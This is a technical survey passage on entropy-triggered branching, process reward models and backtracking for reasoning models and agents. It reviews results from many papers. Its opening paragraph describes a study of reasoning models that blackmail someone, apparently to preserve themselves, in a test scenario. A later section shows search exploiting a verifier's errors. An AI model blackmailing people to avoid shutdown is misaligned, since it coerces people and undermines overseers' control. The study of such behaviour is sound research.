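Resampling a sentence once can underestimate its influence, because the model may express the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When they compared only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that made a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost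 no effect. The result for plans is partly built into the method, since a text that never mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail.

Some reasoning goes wrong gradually, without a forking point. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model progressively longer portions of that reasoning and had it finish 100 times from each point. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The "erosion" that Shen and colleagues describe in coding agents follows a similar pattern. A trigger based on sharp changes would miss both.

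## Branching where entropy is high

Finding a true fork can take thousands of continuations, but reading a token's entropy takes almost no extra compute. Several methods therefore start two or more continuations wherever entropy is high, even though some of these branches will not change the answer. Most of these methods are designed for written reasoning, not for agents.

### Entropy-Gated Branching

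The standard way to search through reasoning is step-wise *beam search*, which keeps K partial solutions, or beams. The model writes W versions of the next step for each beam, a process reward model scores all K × W candidates, and the best K survive. This spends as much computation on copying a number from the question as on choosing a formula. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, branch only where the model is uncertain:

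1. Write the next step for each of the K beams, measuring the entropy at every token.
2. If the entropy stays at or below a threshold, keep the step.
3. If it goes above the threshold, roll back to the first token where it did so and sample W continuations from there.
4. Remove duplicates, score the remaining candidates and keep the best K.

Suppose a model pricing a bond writes "Discount each coupon at the" with low entropy, then reaches a high-entropy choice between "yield" and "coupon rate". The method keeps those five words and samples W continuations.

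If U of the K beams are uncertain, the number of candidates is K + (W − 1)U. With K = W = 4 and one uncertain beam, there are 7 candidates, compared with 16 for beam search. If all four beams are uncertain, both methods produce 16. Fewer candidates mean fewer calls to the verifier, which had seven billion parameters and was larger than four of the six models it guided.

Li, Callanan and colleagues tested these six Qwen3 and Llama models on practice questions for two levels of the CFA finance exam and on three sets of mathematics problems. Entropy-Gated Branching was more accurate than beam search in 20 of 30 comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in eight. The table averages the differences over the six models.

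| Benchmark | Average difference from beam search | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I | 0.0 points | 3, 0, 3 |
| CFA Level II | +4.5 | 6, 0, 0 |
| AIME, 2022–2024 | +0.5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| MATH-500 | +1.6 | 5, 0, 1 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 3, 0, 3 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from one finance exam. Even that gain is uncertain, because beam search with Qwen3-4B scores 52.3% in one of the paper's tables and 58.3% in another. The higher score would lower the average gain on that exam to 3.5 points. On other tests, Qwen3-4B lost 3.0 points on CFA Level I and 2.5 on AIME, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 2.8 on GSM8K. The speed advantage is more consistent, with running times 31% to 75% better than beam search.

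Longer reasoning may be a better use of the same resources than branching. On CFA Level II, branching raised Qwen3-8B's score from 51.7% to 61.4%, but switching on the model's "thinking" mode alone raised it to 68.8%. Using both raised it to 73.0%. Thinking mode is typically two to five times slower, and with branching it took about 280 seconds per question instead of 60.

Accuracy depends on the entropy threshold. On MATH-500, thresholds from 2 to 3 bits beat beam search for all three Qwen3 models, while a threshold of 0.5 bits scored 8 to 13 points below beam search. This is odd, since a threshold that low should behave almost like branching everywhere. For Llama-3.2-1B, beam search beat every threshold. The beam-search scores in this tuning experiment are identical to those in the main results, which suggests that tuning and testing shared some questions. If so, the reported gains are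 somewhat overstated.

Li, Callanan and colleagues also report that 39 of 50 high-entropy spikes led to a flawed reasoning step. They give no error rate for steps without a spike, so the figure doesn't show that spikes predict errors. Weak models make many mistakes with or without a spike, and Llama-3.2-1B, whose entropy the paper plots as an example, answered only 26% of the CFA Level II questions correctly without search.

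### EAGer

Entropy-Gated Branching sets how much compute each step of a solution gets. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) also uses entropy to set how much compute each question gets. Its method, EAGer, replaces the common practice of independently sampling a fixed number of complete solutions.

EAGer starts with one solution. When the entropy reaches a threshold, the solution splits in two, with one copy continuing from the most probable token and the other from the second most probable. Both can split again. Splitting stops when there are M solutions, usually 32 in the experiments, or when 1,000 tokens have passed without a split. No verifier discards any solutions. The method saves tokens because branches share all the text before a split and an easy question may never trigger a split, leaving one solution instead of 32.

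The saved budget can go to other questions. Scalena and colleagues test three versions:

- EAGer-init does not reallocate anything.
- EAGer-adapt gives the savings to questions that reached the cap of M solutions.
- Full EAGer gives them to questions on which every solution was wrong. If such a question produced fewer than M solutions, its threshold also drops by 20%.

Full EAGer requires the correct answers, which are available when a model trains on problems with checkable answers, but not when someone uses the model to find an answer.

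The results also depend on what counts as success. *Coverage*, often called pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one solution is correct. Giving a user a single answer also requires a way to choose among the solutions, such as a majority vote. The table compares EAGer-init, which does not have access to the correct answers, with 32 independent samples on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

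| Model | Coverage, independent | Coverage, EAGer-init | Majority vote, independent | Majority vote, EAGer-init | Tokens used, relative to independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 77% | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 80% | 73% | 67% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 90% | 93% | 83% | 80% | 50% |

One problem accounts for three percentage points here, so the accuracy differences are small, but the savings are large. Across all nine comparisons for these models, which include a set of science questions and a set of coding tasks, the majority vote improved in three, worsened in four and stayed the same in two.

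For the same three models, EAGer-adapt raised coverage in 9 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in 3, usually with far fewer tokens than independent sampling. Scalena and colleagues report its coverage and its share of correct solutions, but not how often a majority vote was correct.

The paper's headline relative gains in coverage are 37% for full EAGer, which uses the correct answers, and 12% for EAGer-adapt, which doesn't. On AIME 2025, these figures match only the results for the smallest model, SmolLM 3B, whose coverage rose from 53% to 73% with full EAGer and to 60% with EAGer-adapt. SmolLM's baseline was weak because it often got stuck repeating "The answer is". None of the three larger models solved more than one additional problem, even with full EAGer.

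Scalena and colleagues justify the trigger with a correlation of about −0.55 between a question's highest entropy peaks and the share of solutions that were correct. This shows that entropy is higher on hard questions, which is enough for deciding how to divide samples among questions, but not that the answer goes wrong at the peak. The threshold was easy to set. They chose it for each model from ten practice problems, and got the same value in 27 of 30 repetitions with different practice problems.

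Branches share the text before a split, so a mistake there passes to all of them. On AIME 2025, GPT-oss with branching produced about 30 solutions per problem, almost as many as with independent sampling, from half the tokens. If the solutions were of similar length, an average one shared nearly half of its text with others. Agreement among thirty branches is therefore weaker evidence for an answer than agreement among thirty independent solutions.

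### Filtering out unimportant tokens

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid branching at words such as "the" and "it", where the uncertainty may be about grammar. It uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. A high-entropy position becomes a branch point only if its most probable token gives a large weight to at least one earlier token. The thresholds for entropy and attention weight are both set at the 80th percentile.

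A simpler filter is a list of tokens that never trigger a branch, such as articles and punctuation marks. It requires almost no computation, but it ignores context, so it never branches at a full stop, even when that token determines whether the model ends its solution or adds a condition to it.

Wei and colleagues compared trees of 20 solutions with 20 independent samples, using three models and seven sets of questions. With trees, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) rose in 15 of 21 comparisons, stayed the same in four and fell in two. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from solving 7 of 30 problems to solving 11. The 14-billion-parameter model's coverage fell from 88.4% to 85.6% on MATH-500. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a selected answer, but it tests whether disagreement among the 20 answers predicts an error.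 Disagreement within the tree predicted errors better than disagreement among independent samples in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly by a small margin.

### A relative threshold and a single path

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first asked whether entropy is higher at wrong steps than at correct ones, which the 39 spikes leave open. They used a language model, with human verification, to mark the invalid steps in a small model's solutions to competition problems. Invalid steps had higher average entropy than valid ones, and entropy rose sharply where the reasoning first went wrong. Over 85% of these first errors came in the first 30% of the solution. The analysis doesn't show how many valid steps an entropy threshold would also flag.

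They also sampled new continuations from the last valid step of failed solutions. In just over 20% of these solutions, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. Branching at exactly the right place would therefore have let the model recover in only a minority of them, although more samples might have produced correct answers for others.

GUARD tests the first token of each new reasoning step and branches if that token's entropy is above the 90th percentile of all entropies so far in the same solution. This threshold adapts to the question and the model, but it may also trigger branching at many ordinary steps, because a model can usually start a new step in several ways.

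At each trigger, GUARD generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps only the continuation with the lowest average entropy. No verifier checks correctness, so GUARD will choose a wrong continuation if it has the lowest average entropy, even when another is correct.

To end long solutions, GUARD also stops branching in the last fifth of the 10,000-token limit. If the model writes "Wait" in that stretch, GUARD replaces the word with a marker that ends the reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

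| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 51.3% | 6,000 |
| Majority vote over four solutions | 53.4% | 21,800 |
| GUARD without the late cut-off | 53.0% | 7,900 |
| GUARD | 59.8% | 6,700 |

GUARD beat the majority vote with less than a third of the tokens. But without the cut-off that makes the model finish in time, it was only 1.7 points better than normal generation. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the cut-off, not on branching alone. Accuracy is also fairly sensitive to the trigger threshold, as raising it to the 95th percentile reduced accuracy to 54.8%.

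When Zhu and colleagues tested EAGer-init with a limit of three solutions per question, it averaged 54.8% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.8% for normal generation. This is a poor test of EAGer, which Scalena and colleagues ran mostly with a limit of 32 and with the option of transferring unused attempts between questions. Still, the result suggests that a few entropy-triggered branches can give worse results than not branching if there is no good way to choose among them.

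### More branches at higher entropy

The methods so far use a threshold, so an entropy just above it produces as many branches as a much higher one. In *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026), the number of branches instead increases with entropy:

B = max(1, ⌊B_max × H / log V⌋)

H is the entropy, V is the vocabulary size, B_max is the largest number of branches allowed, and the brackets mean rounding down. The fraction runs from 0 to 1 because log V is the highest possible entropy.

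Real choices have far less entropy than the maximum possible. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is 17.2 bits, while an even choice between two tokens has 1 bit. That choice would get a second branch only if B_max were at least 35. The method can also compute entropy over a shortlist of likely tokens. With 20 tokens, the maximum is 4.3 bits, and a B_max of 9 is enough to give the same choice a second branch.

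Evans and colleagues argue that branching in proportion to entropy beats a fixed number of branches with the same total computation. Their argument estimates how much computation m a token needs for the chance of choosing wrongly to stay below δ. Up to a constant,

m ≥ log(PP/δ) / Δ²

PP is the perplexity, which rises with entropy. Δ is the gap in value between the best token and its closest rival. This gap is only loosely related to entropy, although the argument relies on it shrinking as entropy rises. Suppose one token has a probability of 50% and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The entropy is about 6 bits, but the top token is still 1,000 times as probable as any other. With two tokens at 50% each, the entropy is only 1 bit, but neither token is more probable. The formula would assign more branches to the first choice, even though the second is harder to settle by probability.

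The proof also concerns finding more probable text, not more correct text. By default, the method scores continuations by the probability the model gives them. It therefore helps when a better solution has a higher probability but choosing one token at a time misses it, and doesn't help when the model gives a wrong solution a higher probability than a right one. Evans and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy on mathematics, coding and science questions than fixed-width beam search with the same number of expansions.

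### Branching between an agent's actions

Scalena and colleagues leave open whether entropy-guided branching works for agents. *ComfySearch* and *Branching Policy Optimization* apply it to agents by branching between actions. This suits agents because an action is the smallest unit that changes the environment, but it makes branching much harder.

Branching a written solution only requires copying the text, but branching an agent's run also requires copying everything the agent can change. For example, if an agent is uncertain which of four colleagues to message and explores all four branches in the live chat system, all four messages are sent, even if three of the branches are later discarded.

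An agent working in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, can avoid this if the system saves the container's state before branching and gives each branch a copy. Shen and colleagues' restarts of failed coding runs show this is feasible for software tasks. Without a saved copy, the system has to rebuild the state by repeating the earlier actions. Starting three extra branches at step 60 would mean repeating 180 actions, and the rebuilt states would match the original only if every action had the same result as before. Many outside services can't be copied or reset.

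The agent can also branch before it acts. It drafts several versions of its next action, a verifier picks one, and only that one takes effect. This needs no copy of the environment, and the rollback in Entropy-Gated Branching would work unchanged. However, the verifier must judge each action without seeing its result. Li, Callanan and colleagues tested their method only in fields with well-established process reward models and leave fields with weaker verifiers to future work.

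GUARD's trigger would work poorly for actions because it checks only the first token of each step and would miss high entropy at a later token, such as one naming the recipient of a message. A system that waits for the whole draft before acting can use the highest token entropy in the draft instead.

Copying environments is easier in training, where agents often work in simulators that can be reset. *Branching Policy Optimization* and full EAGer are both meant for training. High coverage is useful there even if nobody can tell in advance which branch is best, because the training system can score every branch after it finishes. If two branches from the same point end differently, comparing them also shows which choice to reinforce. A deployed agent has to commit to one branch without knowing the outcome, so good results in training don't show that the same trigger would improve its performance.

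### Branch points in the same passage

A limit on the total number of branches can concentrate them in a single passage. When every branch splits in two, five rounds of splitting produce 32 branches, which is EAGer's usual limit. If a model has high entropy at five points while rephrasing the question, it may reach the limit before it starts on the solution.

Entropy-Tree's settings make it likely to branch mostly near the start of a solution. If high entropy and high attention were independent, about one in 25 tokens would pass both filters. With two-way branching, the tree would then reach its limit of 20 solutions after about 125 tokens. If they tended to occur together, it would reach the limit sooner.

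Early branches may be useful. When Wei and colleagues raised the entropy threshold to the 90th percentile, branching moved later in the text and coverage fell. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that most errors start early. Because the threshold partly determines where branches occur, changing it may improve results by moving the branches rather than by detecting uncertainty better.

Other designs spread branching over the course of generation. Entropy-Gated Branching cuts the number of beams back to K after every step, so it can branch again whenever uncertainty returns. GUARD waits 200 tokens after each trigger before it tests another step. An agent could similarly allow only one branch point per action.

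### Entropy compared with random branching

A method that branches selectively can beat one that branches everywhere, even if its trigger is no better than chance. Li, Callanan and colleagues suggest that beam search sometimes fails because the verifier selects poor or very similar candidates. If so, branching less often gives the verifier fewer chances to choose badly, however the branching steps are chosen. Testing whether entropy itself helps therefore requires comparing entropy-based branching with branching at random positions at the same rate.

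Entropy-Gated Branching doesn't do this in its main comparisons, which are with branching at every step and with independent sampling. GUARD's ablations remove individual branches and change its settings but keep the entropy trigger.

Wei and colleagues compared branching at high-entropy tokens with random branching at the same rate, and random branching gave clearly lower coverage. Among these methods, this is the most direct evidence for using entropy as the trigger, though it comes from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and one problem set, MATH-500.

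In a diagnostic test in *ReMAP* (2026), however, a trigger based on changes in entropy scored below random selection. The test was narrow, so it is weak evidence against entropy triggers in general. Entropy-Tree also uses a different signal, the level of entropy. A trigger based on changes can miss a long passage in which the model stays uncertain, and can fire when entropy jumps from very low to ordinary.

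## Step verifiers that trigger backtracking and resampling

A step verifier scores the step itself, while a token's entropy doesn't show whether what the model wrote is right. Entropy-Gated Branching used verifier scores only to choose among candidates after high entropy had triggered a branch. A low score can also make the agent retry the step or return to an earlier point in the run.

### Where the training labels come from

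A process reward model learns to score steps from labelled examples. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral, and the model was trained only on labels up to the first mistake. After each step, the model predicts the label as a single token. The probability of "correct" is the step's score, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. For example, ten steps that each score 0.98 give a solution score of 0.82.

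The labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best verifier so far, so each had to contain at least one step that the verifier had misjudged. In a simulation where a large verifier supplied the labels instead, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions this way gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

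*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with labels computed from rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a given point. A model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The "hard" rule labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while the "soft" rule uses the share of continuations that do.

With four continuations, the hard labels matched human judgment on 86% of 160 steps. More continuations made the labels less accurate, because the model had more chances to recover from a bad step. If the model recovers from a given mistake 10% of the time, the mistake gets a good label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

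Rollouts take more work for agents because each continuation has to start from a restored environment. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) used 16 continuations per step in a comparison in *AgentPRM*, and at that rate labelling one 50-step run would take 800 continuations. *ARBOR* (2026) describes the repeated search requests as prohibitively expensive for search agents. Xi and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the verifier's estimate at one step using its estimates at later steps and the run's final result. Rollouts needed 1.9 times as many tokens as this method on a simulated shopping task and 2.8 times as many in a grid world, and the verifiers trained with rollouts guided search less well.

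Newer methods get labels from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for judging the final result correctly, and reports that the verifier's judgments of individual steps also improve.

A language model can also write the labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers agents that look up documents, human reviewers agreed with a model's labels on 84% of steps. But when a frontier model repeated the labelling, agreement was high for answers (kappa 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for reasoning steps (0.12). A verifier trained on such labels may be much better at judging answers than at judging the reasoning that leads to them.

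### What a score means

Lightman and colleagues' score estimates whether a step is correct, while Wang, Li and colleagues' score estimates whether success is still possible, or likely, from that point. The two can differ widely. If a web agent clicks the wrong link, the step is incorrect, but the chance of success barely changes because the agent can go back. If an agent has deleted a file it needs, its next ten steps may all be reasonable while the chance of success stays near zero.

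The difference matters when a score triggers a check. On a task the agent completes 20% of the time, even good steps may leave the chance of success at 0.25 or 0.30. A rule that rejects scores below 0.5 would reject all of them. On an easy task, the same rule would accept a step that cut the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.60.

Xi and colleagues therefore train their verifier on both the chance of success after a step, which they call *promise*, and the change in that chance, which they call *progress*:

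progress of step t = Q(t) − Q(t − 1)

Q(t) is the chance of success after step t. The formula assumes that the environment responds predictably and that the reward comes only at the end. In the easy task, the bad step has a promise of 0.60 but a progress of −0.35.

They argue that promise alone discourages necessary detours, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment. A perfectly accurate estimate of promise would already include the value of logging in, so the progress term presumably helps by correcting errors in the learned estimates. Search performed worse without the progress term.

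### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Early process reward models score a step directly, whereas generative verifiers first write out an analysis. *GenPRM* (2025) reasons about the step, writes and runs code to test it, and then answers "Yes" or "No", with the probability of "Yes" serving as the score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a generative verifier trained on 8,000 step labels outperformed direct-scoring verifiers trained on far more.

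A generative verifier can catch a mistake that is only apparent after a calculation. But it has to write a new analysis for every candidate step, which may take more computation than producing the step.

### Accept, resample, back up

A simple loop turns the verifier's scores into actions:

1. The agent proposes its next step.
2. The verifier scores the proposal.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent carries out the step and returns to 1.
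4. If not, the agent discards the proposal and tries again, up to m more times.
5. If all m + 1 proposals fail, the agent undoes the previous step and proposes a different one.

A limit on the total number of proposals keeps the loop from running forever. Every step gets one verification, but only low-scoring steps get more samples. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar method in which a verifier scores each step and the agent reflects on its previous steps only when the score is below a threshold.

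Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones. It then accepts 78% of proposals (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). About 92% of the accepted steps are right (0.72/0.78), and each accepted step takes an average of 1.28 proposals (1/0.78).

If errors are independent and all ten steps of a run must be right, the chance of success rises from 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, to 0.923¹⁰, about 45%. The ten steps take about 13 proposals and 13 verifications. Two complete runs without a verifier would take 20 proposals, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 20%. Even if each verification took half as much computation as a proposal, the loop would use less computation than the two runs.

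Backing up is useful because repeated rejections can be evidence that the previous step was wrong. Suppose an accepted mistake makes every possible next step wrong. With m = 2, the verifier rejects three proposals in a row 34% of the time after such a mistake (0.7³), but only 1% of the time after a correct step (0.22³). Three rejections therefore raise the probability that the previous step was wrong from 8% to 73%.

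### Retries that repeat the mistake

The gain from 11% to 45% depends on each new proposal having an independent chance of being right. At the other extreme, the agent always gets 80% of steps right and the other 20% wrong, however often it tries. Resampling then leaves the chance of success at 11%, because the verifier might reject the same mistake several times, but the agent would never propose a correct step to replace it.

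In an intermediate case, the agent always fails on 10% of steps and gets each of the others right 89% of the time, so its average is still 80%. On the steps the agent can get right, the loop raises the share of accepted steps that are correct to 96%, but it can't fix the steps the agent always fails. The chance of completing ten steps correctly is then 23%, about half the chance in the independent case.

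Repeated rejections also become harder to interpret, because they may mean either that the previous step was wrong or that the agent can't do the current one. In the second case, backing up discards good work and returns the agent to the same difficulty. Changing the information in the agent's context may help more than drawing another sample from the same context. In *BacktrackAgent* (2025), which operates graphical interfaces, one module checks whether an action changed the page and another judges whether it helped with the task. If either check fails, a third module rewrites the action, up to a maximum number of times.

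### Backing up when the verifier is imperfect

A verifier may recognise a mistake only after seeing later steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extreme example in which every score arrives one step late. The score given at each step shows whether the previous step was good but gives no information about the current one. A system that only moves forward therefore gains nothing from the verifier, while one that can back up could use the scores.

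They also show how small errors accumulate. Suppose a model writes random strings of a and b, and the verifier overrates every string ending in a by 10%. If the system picks each letter according to the scores, a appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 1,000 letters, this adds about 24 a's, more than the normal random variation of about 16. All the strings are still valid, so the verifier's error distorts the mix of outputs without causing failures.

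Their method, VGB, moves backward or forward at random instead of backing up after a fixed number of rejections. The weight for moving back is the score of the current partial answer, and the weight for each continuation is its probability under the model times its score. If the current text scores 0.6 but its continuations score 0.2 on average, VGB moves back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the continuations also average 0.6, the two directions are equally likely.

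If the scores are exact for finished answers and have bounded errors for partial ones, VGB's results come as close as desired to the correct distribution, however long the text. But the number of moves in the guarantee grows at least with the square of the length, which means 2,500 moves for a 50-step run before constant factors. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small problems, such as balancing 32 brackets, and acknowledge that its benefits mostly required extra computation. VGB also moves back so often that it would suit only agents whose steps are easy to undo.

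### How often to verify

The loop verifies every step, but verification can be less frequent. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines *granularity* g as the number of steps between verifications. Its search method scores a set of partial solutions, keeps the best, extends each by g − 1 steps without checking, then generates several versions of the next step and repeats. When g = 1, this is beam search, which verifies every step. When g equals the length of the solution, it is best-of-N, which verifies only finished solutions.

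Over two steps, the score changed by less than 1% of its range more than half the time, which suggests that many verifications were redundant. The best interval between verifications depended on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a strong seven-billion-parameter model did best when verified every three steps, while a weaker three-billion-parameter model needed verification at every step.

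The next table gives results for the strong model when Chen and colleagues chose the interval using separate practice problems. Diverse tree search also verifies every step. The three comparison methods used almost the same amount of computation.

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse tree search | Adjusted interval | Computation, relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
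| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The method solves only two to five more problems out of 500 than diverse tree search, so its main benefit is that it uses less computation. The headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing the interval on the test problems. When the interval is chosen on practice problems, the largest gain is 3.2 points.

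Most of the saving comes from generating fewer versions of steps, not from running the verifier less. With four versions at each branching point, beam search generates four versions of every step. With g = 3, the search generates four versions of one step and one version of each of the next two, an average of two per step. Because the experiments changed how often the search branches along with how often it verifies, they can't separate the two effects.

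Harder problems within MATH-500 needed more frequent verification. But on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent verification usually worked better given enough computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that those problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the verifier's scores are less reliable on them. With large budgets, a seven-billion-parameter verifier used every two steps beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step. The study left out generative verifiers, which earlier work had found inefficient at equal computation.

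*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which harder problems call for finer verification, consistent with Chen and colleagues' results. More computation also favours finer verification in the model, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it mostly favoured longer intervals between checks. The model assumes that finer verification is more accurate, which may not hold for fragments of reasoning because they can be difficult to judge before the thought is complete.

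For an agent, the interval also has to end before any action that it can't undo.

### Verifiers for web, tool and coding agents

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) argue for verifying a web agent's steps instead of its finished attempts. A model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and let a verifier choose one, but an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight may buy eight tickets.

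The verifier turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals. After each proposed action, it estimates the probability that each item is complete and the probability that it is in progress. The score is the average across items, with the in-progress probability counted at half. If the verifier assigns full probability to two of four items being complete, one being in progress and one not having begun, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.63. The training data contains 40,000 comparisons between an expert's action and a rejected alternative.

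In a search with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this verifier raised success on WebArena-lite, a set of web tasks, to 34.55%. Using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier instead gave a success rate 10.9 points lower and cost ten times as much. Verification by a large general model can be expensive. Kim and colleagues estimate that a tree search using GPT-4o on WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task.

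They also tested whether verifiers ranked the expert's action above four alternatives at every step of a run. Their eight-billion-parameter model did so in 85% of WebArena runs and 51% to 61% of runs in another collection, Mind2Web. GPT-4o with a checklist did so in 5% to 15%. The WebArena figure comes from only 69 examples, and some of the rejected actions may have been valid.

A verifier that scores an action before the agent takes it may lack important information. *WebOperator* (2025) points out that the full state of a website can include database entries and browser cookies that the agent can't see. A verifier might approve a click on "Submit" when the page doesn't show that an order has already gone through.

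In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the verifier chooses among k proposed actions at every step. Success on tool-using customer-service tasks and on command-line tasks rose with each increase in k, up to nine. But nine proposals take nine times as much sampling as one, so this doesn't show that choosing at every step is better than making several complete attempts. In coding, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores steps against a rubric during training, because the final tests don't show which of tens or hundreds of steps contributed to the result. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the step verifiers of tool-using agents.

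An agent can verify its steps without slowing down. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), V-Droid, a phone agent that scores candidate actions before choosing one, takes 4.3 seconds per step, compared with over 20 seconds for typical phone agents. The survey also notes that GUI-Shepherd's developers have not reported how often their step verifier runs or how long it takes. Without such figures, it is hard to compare a verifier's improvement in success with what the same computation could achieve if used another way.

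Results on backtracking are less complete. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which operates graphical interfaces, backtracked in 35.8% of tasks and returned to a valid state in 65.5% of attempts, taking an average of 2.72 steps per attempt. If each of those tasks had one attempt, recovery failed in about 12% of all tasks. The agent outperformed its baseline in most applications, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. *Instruction Agent* (2025) reports a much smaller test, in which five of 20 tasks needed a retry and two of those also needed backtracking. The agent still failed when an early error had taken it too far off course.

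### When search finds the verifier's mistakes

An agent that samples more candidate steps is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that the verifier overrates. Suppose 1% of candidates are wrong steps that the verifier scores above everything else. If the agent takes the highest-scoring candidate, it picks one of these wrong steps 4% of the time with four candidates, 47% of the time with 64, and 92% of the time with 256.

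The accept-or-resample loop is less vulnerable because it stops at the first proposal that passes the threshold. In the earlier example, about 92% of accepted steps are right whether the agent is allowed two retries or 20. A very high threshold removes this protection, because the only steps that pass may be mistakes that the verifier overrates.

Xi and colleagues' results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, show how much verifier quality matters as search widens. The columns give the number of candidates per step.

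| Agent model and verifier | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, final-result verifier | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, promise only | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, promise and progress | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, final-result verifier | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, promise only | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, promise and progress | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

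Without search, the agents trained on expert runs succeeded 30.5% and 46.0% of the time. The smaller model therefore did far worse with the widest search using the final-result verifier than with no search. Xi and colleagues suggest that search may have exploited the verifier's errors. Another possible cause is that the verifier was trained on complete runs but had to score incomplete ones. The larger model's later declines are small for a test of 100 tasks.

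Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics. As the number of candidate solutions grew, accuracy tended to fall with 7-billion-parameter verifiers but kept rising with 70-billion-parameter ones. A small verifier choosing among a large model's solutions did worse than a majority vote.

A verifier can also become less accurate when the agent changes. Before reinforcement learning, Wang, Li and colleagues' verifier beat a majority vote on MATH-500 by 37.3% to 35.1%. After they used the verifier to train the agent, the agent improved, but the verifier lost to the vote by 41.1% to 42.3%. They suggest that the verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger agent. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, also warns that after training against a verifier, its scores overstate the real improvement and its calibration no longer holds.

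A verifier can sometimes handle a subject it was not trained on. Lightman and colleagues' verifier, trained on mathematics, also did better than the alternatives on physics and chemistry exams, though these questions still had short written solutions. An operator who gives a verifier new tools or a new agent to judge would need newly labelled steps to check whether the old threshold still works.

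### Actions that backing up cannot undo

Undoing a step in written reasoning means deleting text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which the system can only sometimes reverse. Cutting back the context alone can make things worse, because an agent that has sent a message may send it again if the record of sending it is deleted.

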